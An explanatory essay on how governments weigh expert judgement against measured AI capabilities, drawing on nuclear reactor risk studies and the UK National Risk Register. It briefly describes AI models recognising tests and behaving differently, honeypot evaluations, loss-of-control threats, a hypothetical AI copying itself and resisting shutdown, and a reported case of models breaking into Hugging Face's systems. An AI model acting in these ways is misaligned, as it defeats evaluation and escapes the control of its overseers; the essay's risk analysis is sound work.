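# How governments weigh expert judgement about future harms against measured capabilities

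## What a test can show and what experts must judge

Governments sometimes have to decide what to do about a catastrophe that has never happened. Part of the evidence comes from measuring what a technology can do today. The rest comes from expert judgement, meaning a specialist's estimate of something nobody has measured or nobody can yet measure. Reactor safety and public health have relied on such estimates for decades. The problem is especially acute for artificial intelligence, because developers and government institutes now test new models extensively, but there are no past cases of the worst harms people fear from them.

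An official advising a minister on whether to restrict a new AI model might have two documents about it. One is a report of how many hacking tasks the model completed over several weeks of testing. The other is a letter in which forty scientists warn that models of this kind could cause a catastrophe within a few years.

The test report is a capability evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do under stated conditions. Many such evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. The letter is expert judgement but not a forecast, which is a statement, usually with a probability and a date, that people can later check against what happened. "Could" and "a few years" are too vague to check. If the scientists had given a 5% chance of a specified kind of attack before the end of 2030, the official could have compared that forecast with what happened. A single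 forecast like this would prove little, since events with a 5% chance usually don't happen, but many such forecasts would show how far to trust the people who signed. Some surveys do ask AI researchers for a probability of catastrophe, but people disagree about whether officials should use the answers.

The official needs to know what the model can do, what it tends to do when it has a choice, and what harm would follow in the world. Her test report mainly covers the first of these, capability. The model's tendencies, which researchers call propensities, are harder to test. One method is the "honeypot", a staged situation in which a model could do harm apparently unobserved. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a honeypot can catch a model behaving badly but cannot show that it would behave well elsewhere.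 Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. This makes a clean result even weaker evidence of good behaviour. The harm that would follow also depends heavily on factors outside the model, including who might misuse it and what defences they would meet.

### From capability to harm

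A risk model connects capability to harm. It is a chain of steps from one to the other, with a probability or a quantity for each step. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, borrow the form from older safety-critical industries and reduce it to a product:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

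They split the attempts again, into the number of people or groups who try and how often each tries. They object that AI companies set thresholds (levels at which a safeguard begins to apply) for capabilities, which are only a source of risk, and never measure the risk itself. By contrast, US aviation rules require that a failure that prevents safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

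The numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a destructive attack, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 a year, or one a decade. If a new model raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.3 a year.

A model does not have to be exceptional to produce a jump of that size. An attack with five necessary steps, each with a 40% chance of success given that the step before it worked, succeeds about 1% of the time (0.4^5). If every step rises to 50%, the figure rises to about 3%. Making one step certain and leaving the other four at 40% raises it only to about 2.6%. This is one reason a high score on a single skill is weaker evidence of harm than it seems.

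So far the official has a tripling, from 0.1 to 0.3. But nobody has counted the attempts. If the experts she consults put them anywhere from 1 to 30 a year, her answer changes much more than the model changed it:

| Attempts a year | Expected successes at 1% | Expected successes at 3% | Chance of at least one success at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 60% |

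The last column assumes that the attempts are independent. When the model is used, expected successes range from 0.03 to 0.9, a thirtyfold difference. In this example, the quantity that experts must judge matters ten times as much as the effect that the tests give evidence about.

This won't always be the result, since the example assumes a wide range from the start. There is some sign of the same pattern in practice. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates, and the answers varied far more on quantities such as the number of attackers than on probabilities. However, probabilities cannot exceed 1, which limits how far they can vary, and all the factors added similarly to the uncertainty in the finished risk models.

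Even more of the estimate depends on judgement, for two reasons. First, the 3% is itself partly a judgement, because a test can show that the model completes certain tasks, but somebody must then judge how this affects a real attacker's chances. Second, changing one of the numbers being multiplied can change the others, because an attack that has become easier may attract people who would not have tried it before.

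### The limits of the test

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Completing a task in a test shows that the model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not find a way to bring it out.

A test can greatly understate what a model can do. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that the model then exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts, which a reader could not have foreseen from the original 5% score.

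Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests of observed behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. This seems logically right but a little too strong in practice, as they acknowledge for misuse by people. In such cases, testers need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out the model's abilities, which they might manage if they have versions of the model without safety training and the attackers do not. This is plausible if the attacker is an amateur, but much less so if it is a state. Barnett and Thiergart see no comparable assurance for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester found.

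A high score can also overstate what a system can do outside the test. OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that test results can be inflated and that test conditions can differ materially from those in the real world. The score sets a lower bound on capability only for the tasks tested, and that bound may not hold on a defended network or in a working laboratory. Some faults, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts.

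Tests provide even less evidence about models that do not yet exist. The usual approach is to look for precursors, lesser abilities that are expected to appear before the dangerous one, and to stop or add safeguards when they do. This works only if the precursor appears first and testers have time to notice it before the dangerous ability follows. Nobody has a method for predicting how long that gap will be, and a single improvement in training might produce both abilities at once.

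Tests also depend on judgement, so the official would be wrong to treat one of her two documents as fact and the other as opinion. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the assumptions behind a reassuring result. Testers must have thought of the relevant routes to harm, chosen substitute tasks that a dangerous model could not fail, and tried hard enough to make the model succeed. Each of these assumptions is an expert's opinion about something unmeasured, and the paper proposes that regulators require developers to write them down and defend them before outside reviewers.

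Using human baselines requires further judgement. Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. This is a reasonable but noisy measure of difficulty, because a repetitive task can take a long time without being hard, and the fastest team is not typical. Someone must also decide what score would make a model worrying. Whether that is 50% or 80% of the tasks depends on what an attacker could do with a model at that level, which the score alone cannot show.

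### Putting questions to experts

If officials must rely on judgement, how they collect it matters. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, questioning and combining experts' estimates, including their uncertainty. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a version that grew out of Australian biosecurity work. IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate.

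The work begins with the wording. "Is misuse likely?" will not do, because two experts can agree on the answer and mean different things by it. A usable question fixes the place, the period, the unit and what counts: how many attempts to shut down part of the national grid by computer intrusion will the grid's operator record in 2028? The organisers recruit perhaps ten to twenty people and look for variety among them, since age, publications and reputation turn out to be poor guides to who will estimate well. (The forty signatures on the official's letter are therefore weaker evidence than they look, however eminent the names.)

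Each expert answers alone, giving first the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then a best guess, and finally how confident they are that the truth lies inside the range. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider other outcomes before they settle on a best guess. An analyst then widens or narrows the ranges to a common level of confidence, usually 80% or 90%. In another invented example, an expert gives a range of 4 to 25 attempts, with a best guess of 10, and is 60% sure of the range. To reach 80%, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of 2 to 30.

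Next, the experts see everyone's answers under codenames and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value very high or very low. The discussion is for clearing up misunderstandings and sharing evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. Each expert then gives a second, private estimate, and the analyst averages the results. An elicitation in rounds like this one, where experts see the group's anonymous answers and may revise their own, is called a modified Delphi study.

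In one exercise, experts made estimates about crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first-round average was 10.16, against a true value of 0.14. After a discussion, three of the experts changed their estimates and the average fell to 0.32. This improvement is real but overstates the benefit of the method, because all but one of the experts had started at 0.50 or below, and taking the median would have removed most of the error without any discussion. The discussion did give the group a chance to find out whether the outlier knew something. Hemming and colleagues themselves say that a structured procedure does not guarantee accurate estimates.

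An average gives good and bad estimators equal weight. Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights them by performance. Each expert answers the real questions and a set of calibration questions from the same field, whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn but the expert does not know. For every question, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the scoring with ten questions. A well-calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside the ranges. Three or more would fall outside by bad luck about 7% of the time, four or more about 1%, and five or more about 0.2%. The lower this probability, the lower the expert's accuracy score. A second score rewards narrow ranges, and the analyst multiplies the two. Accuracy scores vary between experts by factors of thousands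 or more, and narrowness scores only by a factor of about three, so accuracy dominates the result and experts can't gain weight by giving narrow ranges that miss the true values. Experts below a cut-off get no weight.

Across 33 studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, only 87 of 320 experts passed the conventional 5% test of statistical accuracy. In a study of what invasive species cost the North American Great Lakes, two of the nine specialists received all the weight. The weighted pair scored 0.928 for accuracy, against 0.044 for an equal-weighted average of all nine. The median estimates were similar, and the main difference was in the uncertainty ranges, which were on average 34% wider with equal weighting.

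*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that early comparisons of this kind scored the weighted combination on the same questions that had set the weights, which may have favoured Cooke's method. Later work used some of the questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combination, and performance weighting still beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. A World Health Organization task force chose Cooke's method for estimating which foods carry which diseases, partly because its performance measures are open to inspection, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*.

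For AI catastrophe, it is hard to find calibration questions that resemble the real one. An expert who is good at estimating last year's unpublished count of ransomware attacks may not be good at estimating attacks with a model that nobody has yet built. Colson and Cooke warn that there may be no predictive expertise to elicit where an outcome depends heavily on human behaviour, as the number of attempts does. A sound procedure would then produce a very wide range, which is still useful to an official who might otherwise have received a single number presented with confidence.

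### False alarms and late action

Even with a range, the official can err by acting on a false alarm or by waiting too long. In the invented example, suppose that each successful attack does $10 billion of damage, and that restricting the model would cost $1 billion a year in lost sales and delayed research but bring the success rate back from 3% to 1%. At one attempt a year, the restriction prevents 0.02 successes and saves $200 million, a fifth of its cost. At thirty attempts, it prevents 0.6 successes and saves $6 billion, so each year of delay costs a net $5 billion in expectation. The break-even point is five attempts a year. This suggests that the experts should be asked how likely it is that the true number exceeds five, since the official mainly needs to know that, rather than the question their letter answered.

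Acting on a false alarm can leave behind rules that do not work and are hard to repeal, and it may make the next warning easier to dismiss. Waiting can remove the option of acting later, because nobody can recall a model once its weights, the numbers that make it run, have leaked or been published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice the "evidence dilemma", which arises because AI systems gain abilities quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly.

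More testing eases the dilemma much more for some harms than for others. A thorough test before release can still come in time to prevent misuse, provided that nobody steals the model first. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Barnett and Thiergart argue that training a model and using it inside the company could already cause this harm. A test at the end of training would then come too late, so the decision to go ahead would have to rest on judgement.

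## Nuclear reactor accidents: how a US regulator came to use expert estimates

In the early 1970s the United States had about fifty commercial nuclear power plants and no serious accident to learn from. Engineers worried most about a core melt. Radioactive decay keeps heating a reactor's fuel even after shutdown, and if all cooling fails, the fuel melts and can release large amounts of radioactivity. US plants had run for some 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a melt. That record was strong evidence against a rate as high as one melt every twenty reactor-years, but it was too short to show whether the risk was one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

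The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted a numerical estimate of the risk of reactor accidents. It had to advise Congress on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the industry's liability for accidents, and some of its officials hoped to convince the public that reactors were safe. In 1972 it put Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in charge of a study that took sixty people three years. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the work in January 1975 and published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number.

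### Estimating a melt from its parts

Rasmussen's team divided the accident into steps and estimated the probability of each. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches forward as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree gives the chance that one of those systems fails by working backwards to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause the failure. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, nuclear engineers already used fault trees, but only to compare designs, because they had too little data to trust the overall probabilities.

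A small example with invented numbers shows how the two fit together. Suppose that a pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years and that emergency cooling must then start. Two pumps, either of which is enough, draw water through one shared valve. Each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, so both fail once in 10,000 if their failures are independent. A maintenance crew leaves the valve shut once in 1,000. The fault tree therefore puts the chance that cooling fails at about 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011. Suppose also that the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor, fails early in one melt out of ten. The event tree then has three paths:

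| What happens after the pipe breaks | Calculation | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.01 × 0.9989 | about 1 in 100 |
| The core melts and the containment holds at first | 0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.9 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| The core melts and the containment fails early | 0.01 × 0.0011 × 0.1 | about 1 in 900,000 |

Tests can measure how often the pumps fail, but how often the valve is left shut depends on how people behave at the plant. The valve accounts for ten-elevenths of the estimated risk. If the crew actually leaves it shut once in 100 times, a melt is about nine times as likely as estimated. The pumps may also share a weakness, such as a bad batch of bearings, which engineers call a common cause. If one in ten pump failures disables both pumps, the estimated chance of a melt nearly doubles.

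The real study covered thousands of such paths. The team used records of failed pumps, pipes and valves, many of them from outside the nuclear industry, and engineers' judgement where no records existed. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way (one in 4,000 to one in 100,000). For the hundred reactors then expected by 1980, that meant a chance of about one in 200 a year.

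The executive summary used these figures to compare reactors with other dangers. According to the summary, a hundred reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill a thousand people, and someone living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year.

### The review and the withdrawal

Representative Morris Udall questioned the summary, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including past critics and defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more.

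The reviewers also defended the use of judgement. They pointed out that racetrack odds are only opinions, yet over many races they match the results closely because people with long experience set them. Engineers on Rasmussen's team had judged individual steps, usually of a kind they knew, rather than simply guessing the chance of a core melt. The reviewers were much more wary of judgements about steps nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of the steel vessel that holds the core.

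The reviewers could not tell whether the estimate of one in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain the range around it was too narrow. Some of the inputs rested on only a few data points. The team had handled common-cause failures badly and had left some uncertainties out of the final calculation.

The clearest example from Lewis and colleagues was the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, all fail together. If the rods fail independently, each once in 10,000 attempts, all three fail once in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred makes the other two rods fail as well, all three fail once in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of these figures, one in a billion, although nothing showed that the true figure lay midway between them. An ordinary average gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues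 would have preferred to use a range whose ends could be defended and carry it through to the final result.

Defenders of the study disputed less of this than one might expect. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on the electricity industry's own reviews, argued that the average estimate was most likely twelve times too high and that the error bars were thirteen times too small.

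The NRC praised the study in 1975 as "soundly based and impressive work", but on 18 January 1979 it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and declared the estimate of overall risk unreliable (NRC 1979). The commissioners still wanted their staff to use the method to compare designs and rank possible accidents, but no longer allowed decisions to rest mainly on the study's probabilities. This was sensible, because an error that affects two designs equally distorts the comparison between them much less than it distorts the estimate of overall risk. In practice the staff became cautious. One senior official later recalled "a chilling effect", according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock.

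### Three Mile Island

Two months later a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

Rasmussen's team had named small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC gave these dangers too little priority in both its research and its regulation. The regulator therefore had a useful warning from a study whose main estimate it had good reason to distrust. The study warned of broad kinds of accident but did not forecast the one at Three Mile Island, since the team had analysed only two reactors in detail, both at other plants.

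The accident says less about the number. Lewis and colleagues counted some 300 reactor-years of US commercial experience with the largest reactors by 1978. The chance of at least one melt in that time depends on the true rate:

| True rate of core melts | Chance of at least one in 300 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the study's estimate) | 1.5% |
| 1 in 4,000 (the top of its range) | 7% |
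| 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% |

A core melt so early is evidence that the rate was higher than the study estimated. After the accident, someone who had thought the study's estimate ten times as likely as a rate of one in 1,000 should have thought one in 1,000 somewhat the more likely of the two. But a single accident cannot show how much higher the rate was, since an accident that early would be only moderately surprising even at one in 4,000.

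The full record fits the study's range better than the first 300 reactor-years did. US plants have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since 1979 without another core melt. One melt over the whole period is about what a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years would produce, and even at one per 20,000 the chance of at least one melt would be roughly 20%. However, the record isn't a clean test of an estimate made in 1975, because the 1979 accident led to changes in equipment and training.

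### NUREG-1150: a fixed procedure for judgement

Official inquiries into the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important to licensing, new designs and inspections. Wellock thinks risk assessment did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

The next large study, the NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, covered five plants. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, its organisers changed how they collected judgement in response to criticisms from Lewis and from a second committee, which reviewed a draft in 1987. The consultants Pickard, Lowe and Garrick had found that most earlier users of expert opinion in this field relied on the experts' common sense, with little help from anyone trained in elicitation.

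The organisers used panels for questions that data could not settle and whose answers were likely to have a large effect on the estimated risk. One question was how much pressure the containment would face if molten fuel broke out of its steel vessel. The organisers chose experts with different views and trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities and recognise common biases, particularly overconfidence. For a later NRC elicitation, the training included practice on almanac questions, whose answers anyone can look up.

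The experts then studied the questions and discussed their analyses as a group, but each gave answers separately, in an interview with a specialist in elicitation. For the pressure question, each expert gave a probability distribution showing how likely they thought each level of pressure was. The analysts averaged these distributions with equal weights, rather than weighting experts by their performance scores as in Cooke's method.

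Averaging experts' estimates can hide a dispute. If three experts put the chance that the containment fails at 5% and three put it at 95%, the average is 50%, which none of them believes. NUREG-1150 limited this problem by repeating the risk calculation many times with values drawn from across the experts' answers, so that a dispute that mattered to the outcome would widen the range of final results. It also documented each expert's answer and reasons, so outsiders could see who disagreed and why.

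On some other important questions, the project's own staff served as the panel, according to a companion NRC volume. This saved effort but meant the panel was not independent. Outside scrutiny was still much better than in 1975. The American Nuclear Society and a committee of nine US and foreign experts both reviewed the report, according to the NRC (1991).

### How the regulator uses the estimates

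The NRC now calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that its officials weigh calculated probabilities alongside engineering judgement, so a low probability does not settle a decision by itself. They also use risk models to judge near misses, by estimating how likely a meltdown would have been if more equipment had failed. When operating records contain too little data to calculate a failure rate, they ask experts to estimate one.

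*Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996) sets out the NRC staff's guidance for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy, which wanted to build the repository, had to predict how rock and buried waste would behave for thousands of years, and could not do so without some expert judgement. The staff accepted formal elicitation as a second choice where collecting data is impractical, but warned against using it as an excuse not to collect data. They had already criticised the department for relying too heavily on experts in place of measurements.

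The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, still argues that plant risk studies assume far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience shows. The hypothetical valve above shows how much this could matter. Lewis and colleagues had noted that WASH-1400 also erred in the other direction, by giving no credit for operators' ability to improvise, as they did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The two errors may not cancel out, so the better answer to critics is to replace assumed error rates with observed ones.

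The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of Lewis's reviewers, raised a deeper objection. He doubted that anyone could add up the known and unknown paths to a melt in so complex a system and be confident that the total was well below the limit set by experience. The other reviewers agreed that no list of paths can be complete. Some were reassured that nobody had yet found a missing path that would double or triple the estimate, but three years was a short time to look. Von Hippel seems to have been right about the overall probability. His objection applies less to using the method to find a plant's weak points, since repairing a faulty valve is worthwhile even if the list is incomplete.

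Expert estimates were workable here partly because engineers had designed the reactors and largely understood how the parts connected. They could break a question about a meltdown into questions about pumps, valves and operators. Many of those parts also had failure records, so experts used judgement to fill the gaps. Murray and colleagues borrow event trees, fault trees and elicitation for their AI risk models, but they have far fewer records of actual harm to work with.

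The NRC can also act on the estimates, because the law requires a plant to have a licence. It can demand an analysis from the owner, question its assumptions and refuse permission if the case is too weak. The agency has used the method for decades on roughly a hundred reactors of broadly similar types. Individual parts fail often enough for it to correct many of the inputs, though core melts are too rare to check the final number.

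## The UK National Risk Register

The NRC assesses one kind of accident at plants it licenses, while the UK government has to compare floods, terrorist attacks, power cuts and pandemics, which have little in common but compete for the same money and attention. It does this by putting them all on one chart. The full analysis, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the government has published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, since 2008. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and covers 95 risks.

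### Scoring a risk

Each risk belongs to a government department, which writes a reasonable worst-case scenario for it. This is the worst plausible form of the risk, leaving out very unlikely extremes. Every department must use this kind of scenario because the chart might otherwise compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published. The guidance tells departments to base the scenario on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or historical precedent, which is much easier to do for floods than for something that has never happened.

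The department then scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these scales:

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

Likelihood means the chance that the scenario happens at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Each of the middle bands covers a fivefold range, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of three moves the score by one step at most. Such wide bands are sensible when many of the estimates rest on judgement.

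The department assesses a risk's impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe effects, so mild effects in some areas do not cancel out a disaster in another.

Finally, panels of outside experts, each with an independent chair, review the department's work. The panels include people from industry, charities, universities and local bodies, partly to guard against groupthink, in which a close group stops questioning its assumptions.

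The two time periods make the chart slightly misleading. A cyberattack with a 4% chance of happening in two years scores 3, but at the same yearly rate its chance over five years would be about 10%, which would score 4. So when a flood and an attack have the same score, the attack is usually more likely in any given year.

### Estimating accidents and attacks

For the 2023 edition of the register, departments estimated the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards from data, modelling and expert analysis, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. For malicious acts, they weighed the intent of potential attackers against their capability, and also considered how vulnerable the targets were.

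The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the register, doesn't publish a formula for combining intent, capability and vulnerability, but an example with invented numbers shows how they interact. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a hostile group decides to attack a water company's control systems within two years. If it does, there is a 30% chance that it has the skills, and a skilled attack has a 50% chance of getting past the company's defences. The likelihood of a successful attack is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%, which scores 3. If AI tools double the chance that the group has the skills, the likelihood rises to 6% and the score to 4. If the company then halves the chance that a skilled attack gets past its defences, the likelihood returns to 3% and the score to 3.

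A capability evaluation of an AI model gives evidence mainly about an attacker's capability. Intelligence analysts must judge the attacker's intent, and engineers who know the water system must judge its vulnerability. These three factors also affect one another, because an attacker may choose the company with the weakest defences. Past attacks are therefore a poorer guide to the future than past floods, since where a storm hits does not depend on how weak the flood walls are.

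### The pandemic entry

For example, the 2026 entry for pandemics describes an outbreak of "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for an unknown pathogen that could cause a future pandemic. In this scenario, up to half the population, or about 35 million people in the UK, falls ill with symptoms, and health and social care services face much higher demand for several years. The UK government gives the scenario an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, meaning a 5–25% chance over five years.

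That likelihood equals about 1–6% a year. As a rough check, two pandemics since 1918 have done damage on anything like this scale in the UK, the influenza of 1918 and COVID-19. Two in 108 years implies a chance of about 9% in any five-year period. Two events are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but even if the true rate were twice as high, the chance would be about 17%, which is in the same band. Experts must still judge whether air travel, laboratory accidents or better vaccines have made the historical rate a poor guide to future risk.

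The impact score is less informative to a planner. A major failure of the water supply, which the government moved up to 5 in this edition, is in the same square of the chart as the pandemic. The Cabinet Office's *Water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water* describes that risk, as it stood in the 2023 edition, as the failure of one or more treatment works in a single region. Both would be terrible, but probably not equally bad. The scale stops at 5, so a disaster that just reaches the top band gets the same score as one a hundred times worse.

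### Planning for the wrong pandemic

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that an influenza pandemic was at the top of the register from 2008 to 2020. According to the 2017 edition, up to half the population could fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people could die. That edition had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, with a worst case of about 100 deaths. COVID-19, a new infectious disease, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

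The register was right that a severe pandemic was among the country's greatest risks, and the death toll from Covid-19 was within its range for influenza. But officials planned for influenza and expected to cope with its effects rather than stop it from spreading, so they had done little to prepare for mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. Mengesha and colleagues blame this poor preparation on the failure to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread the virus. That seems to be only part of the explanation, since a government that had planned to contain any new disease would have been better prepared even if it hadn't foreseen this kind of spread.

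The public inquiry into the pandemic, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. It found that groupthink had often undermined the scientific advice. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent, and too few outsiders challenged them. Ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not question what they heard. The inquiry also criticised how officials commissioned advice. A committee that mostly answers the questions it receives has little opportunity to point out that they are the wrong ones. Structured elicitation alone would not have solved this problem, because even excellent estimates of influenza deaths would have left the plan for influenza in place.

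A House of Lords committee had already identified some of the weaknesses in December 2021. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, criticised the assessment's short time horizon and secrecy. Mengesha and colleagues, citing this report and other work, write that the assessment left out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk less likely than one in 100,000 a year. A review by the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that the government prepare for a wider range of scenarios and pay more attention to how risks affect one another. For example, a national power cut can quickly stop water supplies and telephone networks, so planning for each failure separately understates the danger.

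### What the government changed

The 2023 edition followed the Lords inquiry and the Academy's review. The Cabinet Office extended the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years and limited the register to acute risks, meaning distinct events that need an emergency response. It moved chronic risks, which cause harm gradually over many years, to a separate analysis. Since 2025, officials have updated individual risks whenever new evidence justifies it instead of waiting for the next full edition (BCI, *Navigating Risks in 2025*, 2025).

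The government admitted in its 2025 resilience plan that it "was not as prepared as it should have been" for COVID-19. Its pandemic scenario now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on that plan.

Hallett's inquiry also recommended that the government stop relying on a single scenario for each risk. Officials are reviewing the method with this in mind but will not apply the results until 2027, three years after the inquiry reported. Until then, one scenario has to represent every plausible pandemic. A planner who reads "half the population ill" cannot tell whether the disease would mainly threaten children or the elderly, though the two would need different responses.

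The inquiry wanted an independent statutory body to examine how well the country was prepared. The government chose to convene panels of outside experts instead, as the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in April 2026 (Jarvis (2026), in *UK Resilience Academy*), and it ran a pilot in December 2025. This is an improvement, but the Cabinet Office can presumably ignore a panel it convenes more easily than a body with its own legal powers.

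In the published method, expert panels review an assessment that a department has already made, whereas the IDEA protocol begins with private estimates. People who start from someone else's number tend to stay close to it, so a panel might correct a careless score without reaching the score it would have given independently. The government already has experience with structured expert judgement, which it used to assess how the collapse of ecosystems abroad could threaten national security.

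### Where AI stands

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, as a chronic risk. Darren Jones, then an opposition MP, complained that AI was "barely mentioned", according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023). By July 2026 he was a senior minister speaking for the government about the new edition.

That edition has more about AI, but mainly as something that makes other risks worse. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems*, it adds cyberattacks on water infrastructure, police systems and data infrastructure, and ministers said one reason was the growing power and availability of AI tools. The official guide does not list loss of control over AI among the additions.

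The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 long-term risks and treats AI as a risk in its own right. The government assesses these risks using a different method from the one it uses for acute risks. Departments must also show how AI and other chronic risks could worsen the acute events they are responsible for. This is reasonable for misuse, because the department responsible for the risk of a cyberattack can take account of better hacking tools.

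The register works less well for loss of control. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register treated AI as a chronic risk, and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss of control. Loss of control is therefore not on the chart that officials use to compare AI with a pandemic or a power cut.

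The placement also affects planning. The government's National Capabilities Assessment tests readiness in 23 areas of emergency response, such as evacuation, against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios. If loss of control has no such scenario, the assessment cannot test whether the country could respond to it. Mengesha and colleagues also found no body responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. A UK parliamentary committee found it similarly unclear which departments are responsible for which parts of national security.

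Classifying AI as a chronic risk can be defended. Much of the harm people expect from it, such as lost jobs or declining trust in the news, would come gradually. Experts also disagree so widely about loss of control that a likelihood score could seem arbitrary. But the government already scores attacks by people whose intentions it can only guess at, and the chart has error bars to show uncertainty. "Disease X" is a limited precedent for scoring AI, because past pandemics give at least a rough rate and there has been no AI catastrophe.

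A better reason to add an entry is that some AI harms would fit the definition of an acute risk. An AI system that copied itself to rented computers and resisted shutdown, for example, would be a distinct event that needed an emergency response. Smaller incidents have already taken this form. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that in 2026 OpenAI admitted some of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The government could keep the gradual harms in the chronic analysis and put the sudden ones in the register. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, wants the chronic analysis itself to cover extreme risks and to look 15 to 25 years ahead.

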